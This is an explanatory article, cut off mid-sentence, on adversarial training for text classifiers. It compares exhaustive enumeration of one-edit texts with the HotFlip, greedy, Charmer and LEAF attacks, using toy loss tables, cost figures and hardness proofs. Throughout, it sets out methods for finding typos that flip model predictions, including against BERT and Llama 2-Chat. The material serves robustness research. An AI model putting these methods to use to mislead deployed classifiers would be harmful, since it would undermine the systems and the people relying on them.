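# How closely greedy and sampled text attacks approximate the worst case found by exhaustive search in adversarial training

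## What exhaustive search measures in adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model so that small changes designed to mislead it do less damage. A search procedure looks for a slightly altered version of each training example that the model handles badly. The model then learns from the altered version, often alongside the original. Researchers developed much of the method on image classifiers, which can change their answer after an alteration too faint for a person to notice. Small changes can also mislead text classifiers. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) reports that a film-review classifier correctly marked "you've seen them a million times" as negative but switched to positive when "seen" became "sern".

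If the search returns a mildly harmful version of a text when a much worse one exists, the model trains on the wrong example, and anyone who later tests the model with the same search will overestimate its robustness. Text allows an unusually direct check. Because a text is a string over a finite alphabet, only finitely many texts lie within a typing error or two of it, and a computer can often run the model on all of them. This exhaustive search, which papers also call enumeration or brute force, finds the true worst case, which can then be compared with the result of a faster search. Enumeration found the "sern" typo, which was missed by HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose which letters to swap.

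### The objective and the search inside it

A classifier has adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. It also has a loss L(θ, S, y), which is high when the model with parameters θ scores the correct label y poorly on the text S. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the average loss small. Adversarial training averages something else. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it down as one optimisation problem nested in another. With texts in place of their images, it reads:

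min over θ of E [ max over S′ ∈ B(S, k) of L(θ, S′, y) ]

B(S, k) is the perturbation set, which contains every version of S that the attacker may use, including S itself. The edit radius k is the largest number of edits the attacker may make. The "max", called the inner maximisation, selects the version with the highest loss. E averages that loss over texts and their labels. The outer "min" is the training itself, which adjusts θ to make the average worst-case loss as low as possible.

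Mądry and colleagues point out that if the bracketed maximum is small enough, no permitted change can fool the model, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one. This holds only for the true maximum. In practice, a training program runs some attack on the current model, takes the worst text the attack found, and adjusts θ to lower the loss on that text. Danskin's theorem supports this step when the text really is a maximiser. If the attack is weak, the program minimises a smaller quantity than the one in the formula.

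Pixel brightness varies continuously, so an attack on an image can use the gradient of the loss to tell whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and returns the image to the permitted range whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry and colleagues wrote that one can never be certain an attack has found the most harmful example. Their evidence that projected gradient descent came close was indirect. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conceded that the method could still have missed an isolated maximum with a much higher loss.

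Text has no such slope, because no character lies partway between "g" and "h". In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) state formally that a function on a discrete space of texts has no derivative in the direct sense, so they have to build a continuous stand-in before doing any local analysis. A neural network does turn each character or word into a vector, and one can differentiate with respect to those vectors. But a step along that gradient generally ends at a vector that matches no character, and rounding to the nearest real character can lose the gain. Insertions and deletions are even harder to handle this way because they change the length of the input. Text attacks therefore mostly propose candidate texts, run the model on them and keep the one on which it does worst. The number of candidates an attack evaluates on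 the model is its attack budget.

### Levenshtein distance and the texts one edit away

Levenshtein distance is the common measure of small character-level changes. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. The texts "god", "food" and "goods" are each at distance 1 from "good", and "golds" is at distance 2. Swapping two neighbouring letters takes two edits, so a common typo like "godo" is excluded when k = 1.

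A recursive rule computes the distance between two texts. If their first characters match, the distance is the distance between the remaining characters of each text. If they differ, the distance is one more than the smallest distance left after replacing, deleting or inserting a character at that position. When one text runs out, the remaining distance is the number of characters left in the other. B(S, k) is the set of texts at distance k or less from S.

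How large is that set at k = 1? Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, the paper that introduced an attack called Charmer, bound its size with a neat device. Put an empty slot before, between and after the letters, so that "good" becomes · g · o · o · d · with nine slots. A text of |S| characters has 2|S| + 1 of them. Now overwrite any one slot, either with a character from the alphabet Γ or with the empty symbol, and close up the gaps. A letter written over a letter makes a replacement, a letter written into an empty slot makes an insertion, and the empty symbol written over a letter makes a deletion. Every text within one edit of S arises in this way, which gives

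|B(S, 1)| ≤ (|Γ| + 1)(2|S| + 1).

For "good" and the 26 letters of the English alphabet the bound is 27 × 9 = 243. The true number is 230.

| What happens to "good" | Ways to write it | Distinct texts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 100 | 100 |
| Insertion | 130 | 126 |
| Deletion | 4 | 3 |
| No change | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 243 | 230 |

The difference arises because the bound counts slot-and-symbol pairs, and several pairs can produce the same text. Replacing one of the four letters with any of the 25 others gives 100 different words, but deleting either "o" gives "god". Inserting a "g" before or after the existing "g" gives "ggood", and inserting an "o" in any of three slots gives "goood". Each of the nine slots also allows one overwrite that changes nothing, such as putting a "d" where the "d" already stands.

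In general, the bound exceeds the true count by 4|S| − r, where r is the number of unbroken runs of the same letter (three in "good": g, oo, d). This excess does not depend on the size of the alphabet, so with the larger alphabets of real datasets the bound is very close to the exact size. The duplicates waste only a little computation in enumeration, but they matter more for an attack that draws slots and symbols at random, which will try "goood" three times as often as "xgood".

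Sets of this size can be searched exhaustively. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) enumerated them for film review sentences (SST-2) and news items (AG-News), with insertions and deletions allowed. The largest set held 33,742 texts for SST-2 and 85,686 for AG-News. On small convolutional networks and a single graphics processor, checking a set took an average of 2 to 4 seconds for a review sentence and 15 to 29 seconds for a news item. They did not attempt this at k = 2 because the set grows exponentially with the number of edits.

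Those times are tolerable for a test set of a thousand texts but nearly unworkable inside a training loop. At 15 seconds a text, one pass over 100,000 training texts would take more than 17 days, and the next pass would have to repeat the search because the worst text can change whenever θ does. Training therefore relies on faster searches, and enumeration serves mainly as a check on them.

### What a full enumeration gives

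Running the model on every member of B(S, k) gives the exact worst-case loss, which is the value of the inner maximisation for that text, and the text (or tied texts) that attains it. It also shows whether the model classifies every member correctly. The share of test inputs for which it does is the exact robust accuracy, which Huang and colleagues call oracle accuracy. Computing this accuracy can take fewer model runs than computing the worst-case loss, because the search for each input can stop at the first misclassified text, whereas finding the highest loss requires checking the whole list.

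The worst case is exact only for a given model and perturbation set, so two papers can both report exact robust accuracy at one edit and mean different things. The set can also be poorly chosen. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) studies the text encoders that image generators use to interpret captions, and reports attacks that changed "bear" to "beer" and "stop sign" to "shop sign". A generator that draws a beer when the caption says "beer" is correct, so some of the experiments ruled out edits that create new English words. This rule shrinks the perturbation set and can change the exact worst case. Huang and colleagues restricted character edits to replacements by a neighbouring key on an American keyboard, and their largest one-edit set for a news item held only 722 texts.

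A non-exhaustive attack evaluates only some members of B(S, k), so the highest loss it finds cannot exceed the exact worst-case loss. Finding a misclassified text in B(S, k) proves that the input is breakable, but failing to find one does not prove that the input is robust. Attack accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly after the attack, is therefore an upper bound on exact robust accuracy, because it counts every robust input plus any breakable ones that the attack missed.

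Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the exact robust accuracy only if the attack stays within the allowed edits. A program that makes two edits where the rules allow one can push the measured accuracy below the exact value. Running several valid attacks and counting an input as robust only if all of them fail tightens the bound and keeps it valid. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari apply the same asymmetry to reporting. They argue that a successful attack proves a vulnerability without further theory, while a failed attack should be reported with a description of the search.

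Proof methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy. They compute a guarantee that no permitted change alters the prediction, without trying every change, and the share of inputs with such a guarantee is the certified accuracy. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher report all of these quantities in the certification paper. One type of AG-News classifier had a clean accuracy of 74.80% on unaltered texts. At one edit, its accuracy under the Charmer attack was 62.20%, its exact robust accuracy was 62.07%, and its certified accuracy was 38.80%. The attack overestimated robust accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, but without exhaustive search, a reader could have concluded only that the exact figure was between 38.80% and 62.20%.

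### Four ways to score an attack

With the exact answer in hand, "how close did the attack come?" still has more than one meaning. Four scores are in play.

- The loss gap is the exact worst-case loss minus the highest loss the attack found, usually averaged over inputs.
- The share of breakable inputs found is (clean accuracy − attack accuracy) ÷ (clean accuracy − exact robust accuracy).
- The difference in accuracy is attack accuracy minus exact robust accuracy, in percentage points.
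- The hit rate is how often the attack returns the exact worst text, or one tied with it.

An invented example shows how they can differ. The losses below are margins like those Charmer uses. Each margin is the highest score the model gives to any wrong label, minus its score for the right one. A margin of zero or more means that the model misclassifies the text.

| Input | Loss on the original | Exact worst-case loss | Highest loss, attack A | Highest loss, attack B |
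|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| 3 | −2.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | −0.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The model gets all five originals right. Inputs 4 and 5 are breakable, so the exact robust accuracy is 60%.

| Score | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss gap | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Share of breakable inputs found | 50% | 100% |
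| Difference in accuracy | 20 points | 0 points |
| Hit rate | 80% | 0% |

Attack A finds the exact worst text for four out of five inputs and has a smaller loss gap than Attack B, but it misses half of the breakable inputs and so overstates the model's robust accuracy by 20 percentage points. Attack B never finds the worst text, but it still measures robust accuracy exactly because it finds a text that the model misclassifies for every breakable input.

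On any one model, the share of breakable inputs found and the difference in accuracy from exhaustive search rank attacks in the same order. Across models the two measures can disagree, because a small difference in accuracy may only mean that there were few breakable inputs to find. Suppose a model classifies 98 of 100 texts correctly and 96 of them are robust. An attack that finds neither of the two breakable texts overestimates robust accuracy by only 2 points, although its share is zero. On a fragile model with 98 correct and 18 robust, an attack that breaks 76 of the 80 breakable texts finds 95% of them but is off by 4 points.

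The loss gap and the hit rate can disagree just as much. If the worst text's loss exceeds the runner-up's by 0.01 on every input, an attack that always returns the runner-up has a hit rate of zero but a negligible loss gap. If the exact worst-case loss of input 4 rises from 0.5 to 5.5, attack A's hit rate stays at 80%, while its mean loss gap grows from 0.12 to 1.12. The loss gap also depends on the scale of the model's scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the predictions unchanged but makes every margin gap ten times as large, so gaps on different models are not directly comparable.

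For training, the loss gap is the most important score. The training step lowers the loss on whatever text the attack returned, and it makes little difference whether the model gets that text barely right or barely wrong, because margins of −0.1 and 0.1 give almost the same loss under the smooth functions normally used in training. By this standard attack A looks like the better one to train with, but its whole shortfall falls on a single input, which an average hides. Two texts with nearly equal losses may also change θ in different directions, so finding the exact worst text might still matter. The four scores are not enough to determine whether it does.

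Some training objectives allow attacks to be compared only by loss. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, the loss is the squared distance between the original encoder's vector for the clean text and the new encoder's vector for the altered text. This loss uses no labels, so there is no accuracy to compare, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured how far their training attack's loss fell below the brute-force maximum at k = 1. They also want a training attack to produce a model that withstands stronger attacks and to require little computation. An attack with a slightly larger gap can easily be the better choice if it needs less computation.

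People usually publish accuracy when they evaluate a model, so the most relevant score for evaluation is the difference in accuracy, which is how much the published figure overstates the model's worst-case accuracy. The share of breakable inputs found is a better guide to whether the same attack can be trusted on the next model, where exhaustive search may be impossible. The hit rate gives some information about how the search behaves but is of little use for either purpose.

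### Where the idea of ground truth came from

Researchers first compared attacks with a provable optimum on images, where enumeration is infeasible. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) wrote *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* after a series of defences that had looked strong failed against better attacks. (Huang and colleagues cite the paper as *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples*.) They used Reluplex, a program that takes a network and a distance and either proves that no image within that distance of the original gets the wrong label or produces one that does. They started with an adversarial image found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient-based method, and narrowed the distance by binary search until they had the closest adversarial image to within 0.001.

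The inner maximisation in adversarial training is a search for the highest loss within a fixed radius. A search for the nearest adversarial example instead fixes the error and minimises the radius. The two problems are linked because a model is robust at a given radius exactly when its nearest adversarial example lies further away than that.

The network was small, with three layers of 24 neurons and about 20,000 weights, and it classified handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. The comparison used the maximum-change distance, which limits how much any one pixel may change. In the cases where the solver finished, the attack's images were on average about 12% further from the original than necessary. In many cases, the true nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's best, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum.

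They used the same method to test a defence, adversarial training as practised by Mądry and colleagues. On the 35 cases where the solver finished for both the ordinary and the hardened network, the training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. In 7 of those cases, however, the nearest example was closer for the hardened network. The attack's average shortfall was about 12% on both networks, so they found no sign that the hardened network had only learned to resist the kind of attack used in its training.

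The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits this as the first serious calculation of a classifier's exact robustness, and notes that the solver makes it too slow for large networks. Even on the small network, the solver finished only 38 of 90 cases for the ordinary model under the maximum-change distance. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes a verifier two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex for that distance, again on handwritten digits. Text with one edit needs no solver. Huang and colleagues observe that the perturbation set is finite, so one can check it by running the model on each member, which also finds the strongest attack. This works for any architecture, and a larger network only increases the compute per run.

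## How the greedy, gradient-guided and sampled attacks search

A text of 100 characters has 201 slots, so with an alphabet of 70 characters, trying everything within one edit takes up to 14,271 model runs. Trying everything within two edits takes around 200 million. The attacks that people use for training and testing take between one run and a few thousand. They all leave most texts untried, but they skip different ones. Some misses happen by chance, so another attempt might correct them, while others follow from a fixed rule and recur whenever the attack is run on the same text and model.

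As a toy example, take the one-word film review "bad", whose correct label is negative, and an alphabet of five characters (a space, a, b, d and z). The word has seven slots, and each can take any of the five characters or the empty symbol. This gives 42 combinations of slot and symbol, which produce 33 distinct texts. The table gives an invented loss for each combination. The losses are margins, so the model misclassifies a text if its loss is zero or more. The unaltered review has a loss of −2.0. This model ignores a space at the start or end of a text.

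| Slot | Empty symbol | Space | a | b | d | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before b | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.7 | −1.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| 2, the letter b | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 3, between b and a | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.1 | −1.8 | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| 4, the letter a | −0.7 | −0.4 | −2.0 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 5, between a and d | −2.0 | −1.1 | −2.1 | −1.0 | −1.9 | −0.7 |
| 6, the letter d | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
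| 7, after d | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.4 | −1.9 | 0.6 |

The worst text is "badz", with a loss of 0.6. It is also the only text the model gets wrong, so the review will appear robust under any attack that misses it.

### Random sampling

The simplest attack draws K texts at random from the perturbation set, runs the model on each and keeps the one with the highest loss. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) used it as one of several training attacks, with synonym swaps in place of typos. They drew 1,000 altered versions of each text and kept the one for which the model gave the correct label the lowest probability. The attack needs K model runs regardless of the text's length, and their version always uses all of them. On long film reviews from the IMDB dataset, training with this attack took about 249 times as long as ordinary training.

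Suppose K = 6 on the toy table and the draws are "bzad" (−1.1), "bad" itself (−2.0), "baz" (−0.3), "badd" (−1.9), "bbd" (−0.6) and "bada" (−1.5). The attack returns "baz", which falls 0.9 short of the worst case.

Random sampling finds the worst text only if it happens to draw it. One draw from the toy table has a 1 in 42 chance of hitting "badz", and six draws have a chance of about 13%. The draw "bada" had the wrong letter in the right slot, but the attack had no way to use that near miss to guide later draws. However, sampling can reach any permitted text. If the rules permit several edits, it can draw them all at once and may find a pair that does harm only in combination.

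### HotFlip and the gradient estimate

HotFlip needs far fewer runs because it estimates the effect of most changes instead of measuring it. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues designed it in *HotFlip* (2017) for classifiers that read text one character at a time. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label for a news item from World, with 57% confidence, to Science and Technology, with 95% confidence.

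Such a classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character of the alphabet. The entry for the character present is 1 and the rest are 0. Replacing a with b lowers the a entry from 1 to 0 and raises the b entry from 0 to 1. A backward pass, the computation that produces gradients, gives the slope of the loss with respect to every entry at once. HotFlip's estimate for replacing a with b at position i is the difference between two of these slopes:

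estimated rise in loss = ∂loss/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂loss/∂xᵢ(a)

One forward pass (an ordinary model run) and one backward pass are therefore enough to rank every possible replacement in the text. Inserting a letter shifts the rest of the word one place to the right, so HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of replacements from that point to the end of the word and adds up their estimates. It treats a deletion the same way, except that the letters shift left. Longer series tend to have higher sums, so HotFlip divides each sum by √(2N), where N is the number of replacements.

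To make several edits, HotFlip's greedy search applies the best change, computes new gradients on the altered text and repeats. Beam search instead keeps the b best partial results after each edit. For r edits, it needs one forward and one backward pass per text in the beam at each step, or O(br) of each in all. For a text of length L and an alphabet V, measuring every replacement would take about L|V| forward passes per text in the beam at each step, or O(brL|V|) in all. With a beam of 10, three edits, 100 characters and an alphabet of 70, the gradient-guided search takes 30 forward and 30 backward passes, while measuring every replacement takes 210,000 forward passes.

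The estimate can go wrong because a slope describes a very small step and a replacement is a large one. If v is the change to the input, the true rise in loss is

loss(x + v) − loss(x) = slope · v + ½ vᵀHv + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the slope itself changes. HotFlip keeps the first term only. An attacker who alters an image can shrink the step until the other terms hardly matter. A character replacement always has length √2, however, and because no text lies along the way, training on text does nothing directly to keep the loss well behaved there.

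Suppose HotFlip estimates that replacement A will raise the loss by 0.9 and replacement B by 0.4. The true rise for A may be only 0.2, because the loss climbs steeply at first and then levels off, while the true rise for B may be 1.5, because the loss climbs gently at first and then steepens. HotFlip picks A, and it will make the same mistake every time it runs on the same model and text.

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, tested the estimate on a system that translated German into English. They made the replacement with the highest estimate in every word of a sentence, then compared the estimated total rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation, and the estimates varied less than the true values. This correlation leaves a lot of room for wrong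 picks, but it does not give the share of cases in which the top-ranked single replacement is really the worst. The comparison changes every word at once, so it also includes the effects that replacements have on each other.

The translation paper also improved the beam search. The original version ranked a sequence of edits by adding up the gradient estimates for each edit, even though the program had already run the model on the text with the earlier edits applied. The newer version uses the measured loss for the earlier edits and estimates only the effect of the next one.

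HotFlip is a weaker attack in training than in testing. To save time in training, Ebrahimi and colleagues ran a single backward pass and made the r highest-ranked replacements all at once, with r set to 20% of the characters. They left out insertions and deletions. The estimate used to rank each replacement assumes that the rest of the text stays the same, which is false when the replacements are made together. HotFlip also needs access to the model's gradients, and it works poorly on models that group characters into larger tokens, because one typo can change how the whole word is split.

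### Greedy search with measured losses

An attack can avoid the errors of a gradient estimate by running the model on every candidate for the next edit. This identifies the best next edit, but the best first edit may not lead to the best pair of edits. Ivgi and Berant illustrate this with a positive film review. The most harmful single synonym swap lowers the model's probability for "positive" to 0.60, and the second most harmful lowers it to 0.65. A further swap from the 0.65 text can produce either of two texts that the model misclassifies, at 0.40 and 0.45. Greedy search misses both because it continues from the 0.60 text, which is more than one swap away from either.

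A beam of two would have kept both starting points. Ivgi and Berant address the problem with best-first search, which keeps every text it has tried in a queue ordered by loss and goes back to the next-best one when a promising line of edits stops improving. Neither method guarantees finding the worst case, since the right starting point may rank below the beam's cut-off or the budget may run out before the search returns to it.

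*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared search methods for word swaps and gave the number of model runs each needs for a text of W words with up to T substitutes per word. Greedy search tries up to WT swaps in each of up to W rounds, or O(W²T) runs, and a beam of width b multiplies that by b. A variant that needs fewer runs first scores each word once, for instance by masking it and measuring how far the model's confidence falls, then works through the words in order of importance, which takes O(WT) runs. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, with one set of synonym rules, greedy search averaged 810 runs per text, a beam of eight averaged 5,546 and the masked-word ranking averaged 187.

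*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) used greedy search to choose typos. The attacker may swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard. Edits must fall between a word's first and last letters, and the attacker cannot edit very common words or words of fewer than four letters, such as "bad". This perturbation set is much smaller than B(S, 1) in most respects, but it counts a swap as one edit where Levenshtein distance counts two.

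For one edit, the greedy attack tries every allowed change until one flips the prediction. If none does, the input is robust within those rules, so the measured accuracy is exact. For two edits, it keeps the single change that left the model least confident in the correct label, then tries every allowed change to the remaining words. With 500 allowed changes, this takes at most about 1,000 runs of the model, compared with roughly 125,000 to try every pair. For a sentence of length l and m edits, Pruthi and colleagues give the complexity as O(l), compared with O(lᵐ) for exhaustive search.

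On a film-review classifier built on the language model BERT, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8% with one edit of any of the four kinds and to 24.6% with two. The one-edit figure is the exact robust accuracy under the attack's rules. The true two-edit figure could be lower, because the search misses any successful pair that leaves out the best single edit or puts both edits in the same word.

The one-edit search is exact for accuracy but not always for loss, because it stops at the first misclassified text.

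### Charmer: choosing the slot before the character

Charmer reduces the number of runs by choosing where to edit before choosing what to write there. Ivgi and Berant describe the same reduction for synonyms. With n replaceable words and K synonyms for each, choosing the word first and then the synonym takes about n + K runs per edit instead of n × K. But the program has to evaluate a position before trying the real candidates there.

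Abad Rocamora and colleagues judge positions with a whitespace. For each edit, Charmer does the following:

1. It overwrites each of the 2|S| + 1 slots in turn with a space and runs the model on the result. If the slot already holds a space, it deletes the space instead.
2. It keeps the n slots with the highest losses.
3. It tries every character of the alphabet, and the empty symbol, in each of those n slots, and keeps the text with the highest loss.
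4. It stops if the model misclassifies that text. Otherwise it repeats the whole procedure on the new text, up to k times in all.

Charmer needs (2|S| + 1) + n(|Γ| + 1) runs per edit, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues normally use n = 20. For a text of 100 characters and an alphabet of 70, that is 201 + 1,420 = 1,621 runs, about a ninth of full enumeration. A faster version with n = 1 needs 272. In their tests on a BERT news classifier, with up to 20 edits per text, Charmer took an average of 8.7 seconds, the fast version 3.1, and the greedy attack of Pruthi and colleagues 49.5.

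Charmer tries every symbol in the slots it keeps, so with one edit it can miss the worst text only by discarding that text's slot. This happens on the toy table. With n = 2, the whitespace test ranks slot 4 first (−0.4) and slot 2 second (−0.6). Charmer tries all six symbols in both and returns "bzd", at −0.1, after 19 runs. It never tries the worst text, "badz", which needs an edit in slot 7. That slot tied for last in the test because the model ignores a space at the end of a text. Raising n to 5 doesn't change the result. At n = 6 the result depends on how the program breaks the tie between slots 1 and 7, and Charmer would need 43 runs, one more than exhaustive search. If the test character had been z instead of a space, slot 7 would have ranked first.

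The toy model's blind spot also occurs with the standard tokenisers of BERT and of CLIP, the family of text encoders in *Robustness in Both Domains*. These tokenisers discard spaces at the ends of a text and treat a double space like a single one, so a test space does nothing at the start or end of a sentence or on either side of an existing space. A sentence of ten words has 20 such slots, which are where an attacker would add a letter to the beginning or end of a word. These slots can reach the top n only if most other slots also score poorly. This may often weaken the attack only slightly, since changing the last letter of a word can do as much harm as adding one after it, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that.

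An average sentence in the SST-2 film reviews has about 214 slots, so n = 20 keeps fewer than one in ten. Attacks on large language models use a tighter filter. For Llama 2-Chat, Abad Rocamora and colleagues set n = 1. They first masked each token to find the most important ones, then ran the whitespace test only inside those.

With two or more edits, Charmer is greedy and, like any greedy search, can miss the pair with the highest loss. It retests every slot after each edit, whereas older attacks such as DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank positions only once. Stopping early can also miss the worst case, because an attack that halts when one edit causes a misclassification never searches for the highest loss within two edits.

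### LEAF: a fixed number of random trials

Charmer needs more test runs for longer texts, which makes it awkward to use in training. At the first step alone, a caption of 30 characters needs 61 test runs and one of 300 characters needs 601. A graphics processor is most efficient when it handles many texts together in a batch of predictable size, so it is hard to attack captions of mixed lengths in parallel.

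*Robustness in Both Domains* introduced LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), a training method whose attack replaces both exhaustive steps with random draws. For each sentence, the attack draws ρ slots at random, overwrites each with a space, and keeps the slot with the highest loss. It then draws ρ characters at random, writes each into that slot, and returns the text with the highest loss. It repeats both steps for each further edit.

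The cost is 2ρ runs per edit for a sentence of any length. A batch of B sentences becomes two rounds of B × ρ texts, and with the usual settings of B = 128 and ρ = 50 each round holds exactly 6,400. Abad Rocamora and colleagues timed the attacks on batches of 128 sentences:

| Attack | Seconds per batch | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Charmer, n = 20 | 118.19 | 53.68 |
| Charmer, n = 1 | 15.17 | 28.98 |
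| LEAF, ρ = 50 | 3.23 | 0.17 |
| LEAF, ρ = 20 | 1.83 | 0.11 |

LEAF was about five to eight times faster than the fast version of Charmer. It also took nearly the same time on every batch, while Charmer's times varied widely.

At ρ = 1 the attack is a random edit. It draws one slot, then one character, and keeps both whatever the loss, so the two model runs do not affect the result.

On the toy table with ρ = 3, suppose LEAF draws slots 3, 5 and 7. Their whitespace losses are −1.0, −1.1 and −2.0, so it keeps slot 3. It then draws a, d and z, which give losses of −2.1, −1.3 and −1.1, and returns "bzad" at −1.1. LEAF drew both slot 7 and the letter z, which together make the worst case, "badz", but the whitespace test discarded slot 7 before z was drawn. On this table, LEAF can keep slot 7 only if all three of the slots it draws are 1 or 7, which happens about 2% of the time. Plain random sampling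 with the same six runs finds "badz" 13% of the time. The table was designed to exaggerate this flaw. When the loss from putting a space in a slot is a good predictor of the loss from other characters, the test concentrates the second round of draws where they are most useful.

The run also shows a smaller defect in LEAF, which returned a text with a loss of −1.1 although it had already evaluated "b ad" at −1.0. This happened because the published pseudocode makes the final choice only among the texts from the second round. If all three character draws had been "a", LEAF would have returned "baad", at −2.1, which is less harmful than the original review. With 50 draws per round, it should rarely return a result this bad. Charmer cannot return a text less harmful than the original, because the symbols it tries in each kept slot always include one that leaves the text unchanged.

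Two other gaps remain however large ρ is. LEAF's pseudocode draws characters from the alphabet without the empty symbol, so LEAF never deletes a character. LEAF also tests each slot by writing a space into it, so if the slot already holds a space, the text doesn't change and the test measures no effect. Charmer tests such a slot by deleting the space instead, and has found harmful edits there. One of its altered image captions reads "mountedaupside-down", with a letter in place of the space.

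When LEAF applies the rule against new English words, it replaces any candidate that breaks the rule with the original sentence. This can restore the original as a fallback, but each replacement uses up one of the ρ trials.

### Costs and failure points

In the table, M is the number of edits that Pruthi and colleagues' rules allow for a given text. The third column is for one edit to a 100-character text with a 70-character alphabet.

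| Attack | Model runs for k edits | Runs for one edit | Where it can miss the worst text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Grows exponentially with k | Up to 14,271 | Nowhere |
| Random sampling | K | K | None of the K draws is the worst text |
| HotFlip with beam width b | About bk forward and bk backward passes | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | The slope misjudges a full replacement; the beam drops the first edit of the best sequence |
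| Pruthi and colleagues | At most about kM | At most M | With one edit, only by stopping at the first success; with more, when the worst combination lacks the best single edit or changes one word twice |
| Charmer | About k × (slots + n × (alphabet size + 1)) | 1,621 at n = 20; 272 at n = 1 | The whitespace test discards the slot; with more edits, greedy choice and early stopping |
| LEAF | 2ρk | 100 at ρ = 50 | The program never draws the slot or the character; the whitespace test discards the slot; the worst text needs a deletion |

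## What theory guarantees about greedy and sampled search

At an edit radius of one, greedy search that tries every symbol in every slot is exhaustive search, so it is guaranteed to find the worst text. Greedy search can miss that text only if it takes shortcuts, such as Charmer's whitespace test. With two or more edits, it can miss the worst text even without shortcuts.

### Two typos that do harm only together

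Suppose the review is "dull, slow film", the correct label is negative, and the attacker may make any two of three typos. The losses are margins, as before, so the model misclassifies the review when the loss is zero or above.

| Typos | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | −2.0 |
| film → fim | −1.5 |
| dull → dul | −1.8 |
| slow → slo | −1.9 |
| fim and dul | −1.3 |
| fim and slo | −1.4 |
| dul and slo | 0.7 |

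For this model, either "dull" or "slow" is enough evidence of a bad review, so the loss hardly rises until both words are misspelled. Greedy search starts with "fim", which raises the loss most on its own, then adds "dul" and returns a text with a loss of −1.3. The exact worst-case loss is 0.7, so the loss gap is 2.0 and the review wrongly counts as robust. A beam of two keeps both "fim" and "dul" after the first round, then adds "slo" to "dul" in the second and finds the misclassified text.

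The wider beam succeeds here because there is only one decoy. A second harmless typo at −1.6 would push "dul" out of a beam of two, and in general b decoys can make a beam of width b fail. A text of 100 characters has thousands of possible single edits, and one edit from a damaging pair may rank anywhere among them.

### Why no fast method can always find the worst case

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proves that finding the best combination of replacements is NP-hard for classifiers in general. An algorithm that solved every case in time polynomial in the text's length would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

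Their proof turns subset sum, the known hard problem of deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given target, into an attack. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 13 and the target is 18, the text has four words, each contributing one of the numbers, and each word has a replacement that contributes zero. The classifier's score rises as the total approaches 18, so the best attack replaces the first and third words, leaving 5 + 13. Anyone who could always find the best attack quickly could therefore solve subset sum quickly.

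Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give a result closer to the question of robust accuracy. They ask whether flipping at most k bits of a binary input can change the predicted class. This problem is NP-complete for multilayer networks with the common ReLU activation, but solvable in polynomial time for a perceptron, a single layer that adds up weighted inputs. The contributions of the flips add up in a perceptron, so one can rank the flips separately and take the top k. Greedy search is therefore exact for a perceptron, and the difficulty in multilayer networks comes from interactions between edits.

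Both hardness results apply when the number of edits can grow with the input. For a fixed k, the number of texts within k edits grows polynomially with length, so enumeration at k = 2 takes polynomial time even when it requires 200 million model runs. The hardness results also concern the worst possible classifier, so they don't establish whether the search is hard on the networks that people train.

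### Diminishing returns and the 1 − 1/e bound

Greedy search does come with a guarantee if edits have diminishing returns. Let f(X) be the highest score an attacker can reach by changing only words in the set X. This score never falls as X grows, because the attacker can always leave the extra words alone. It is submodular if, whenever X is contained in Y and w is a word outside Y,

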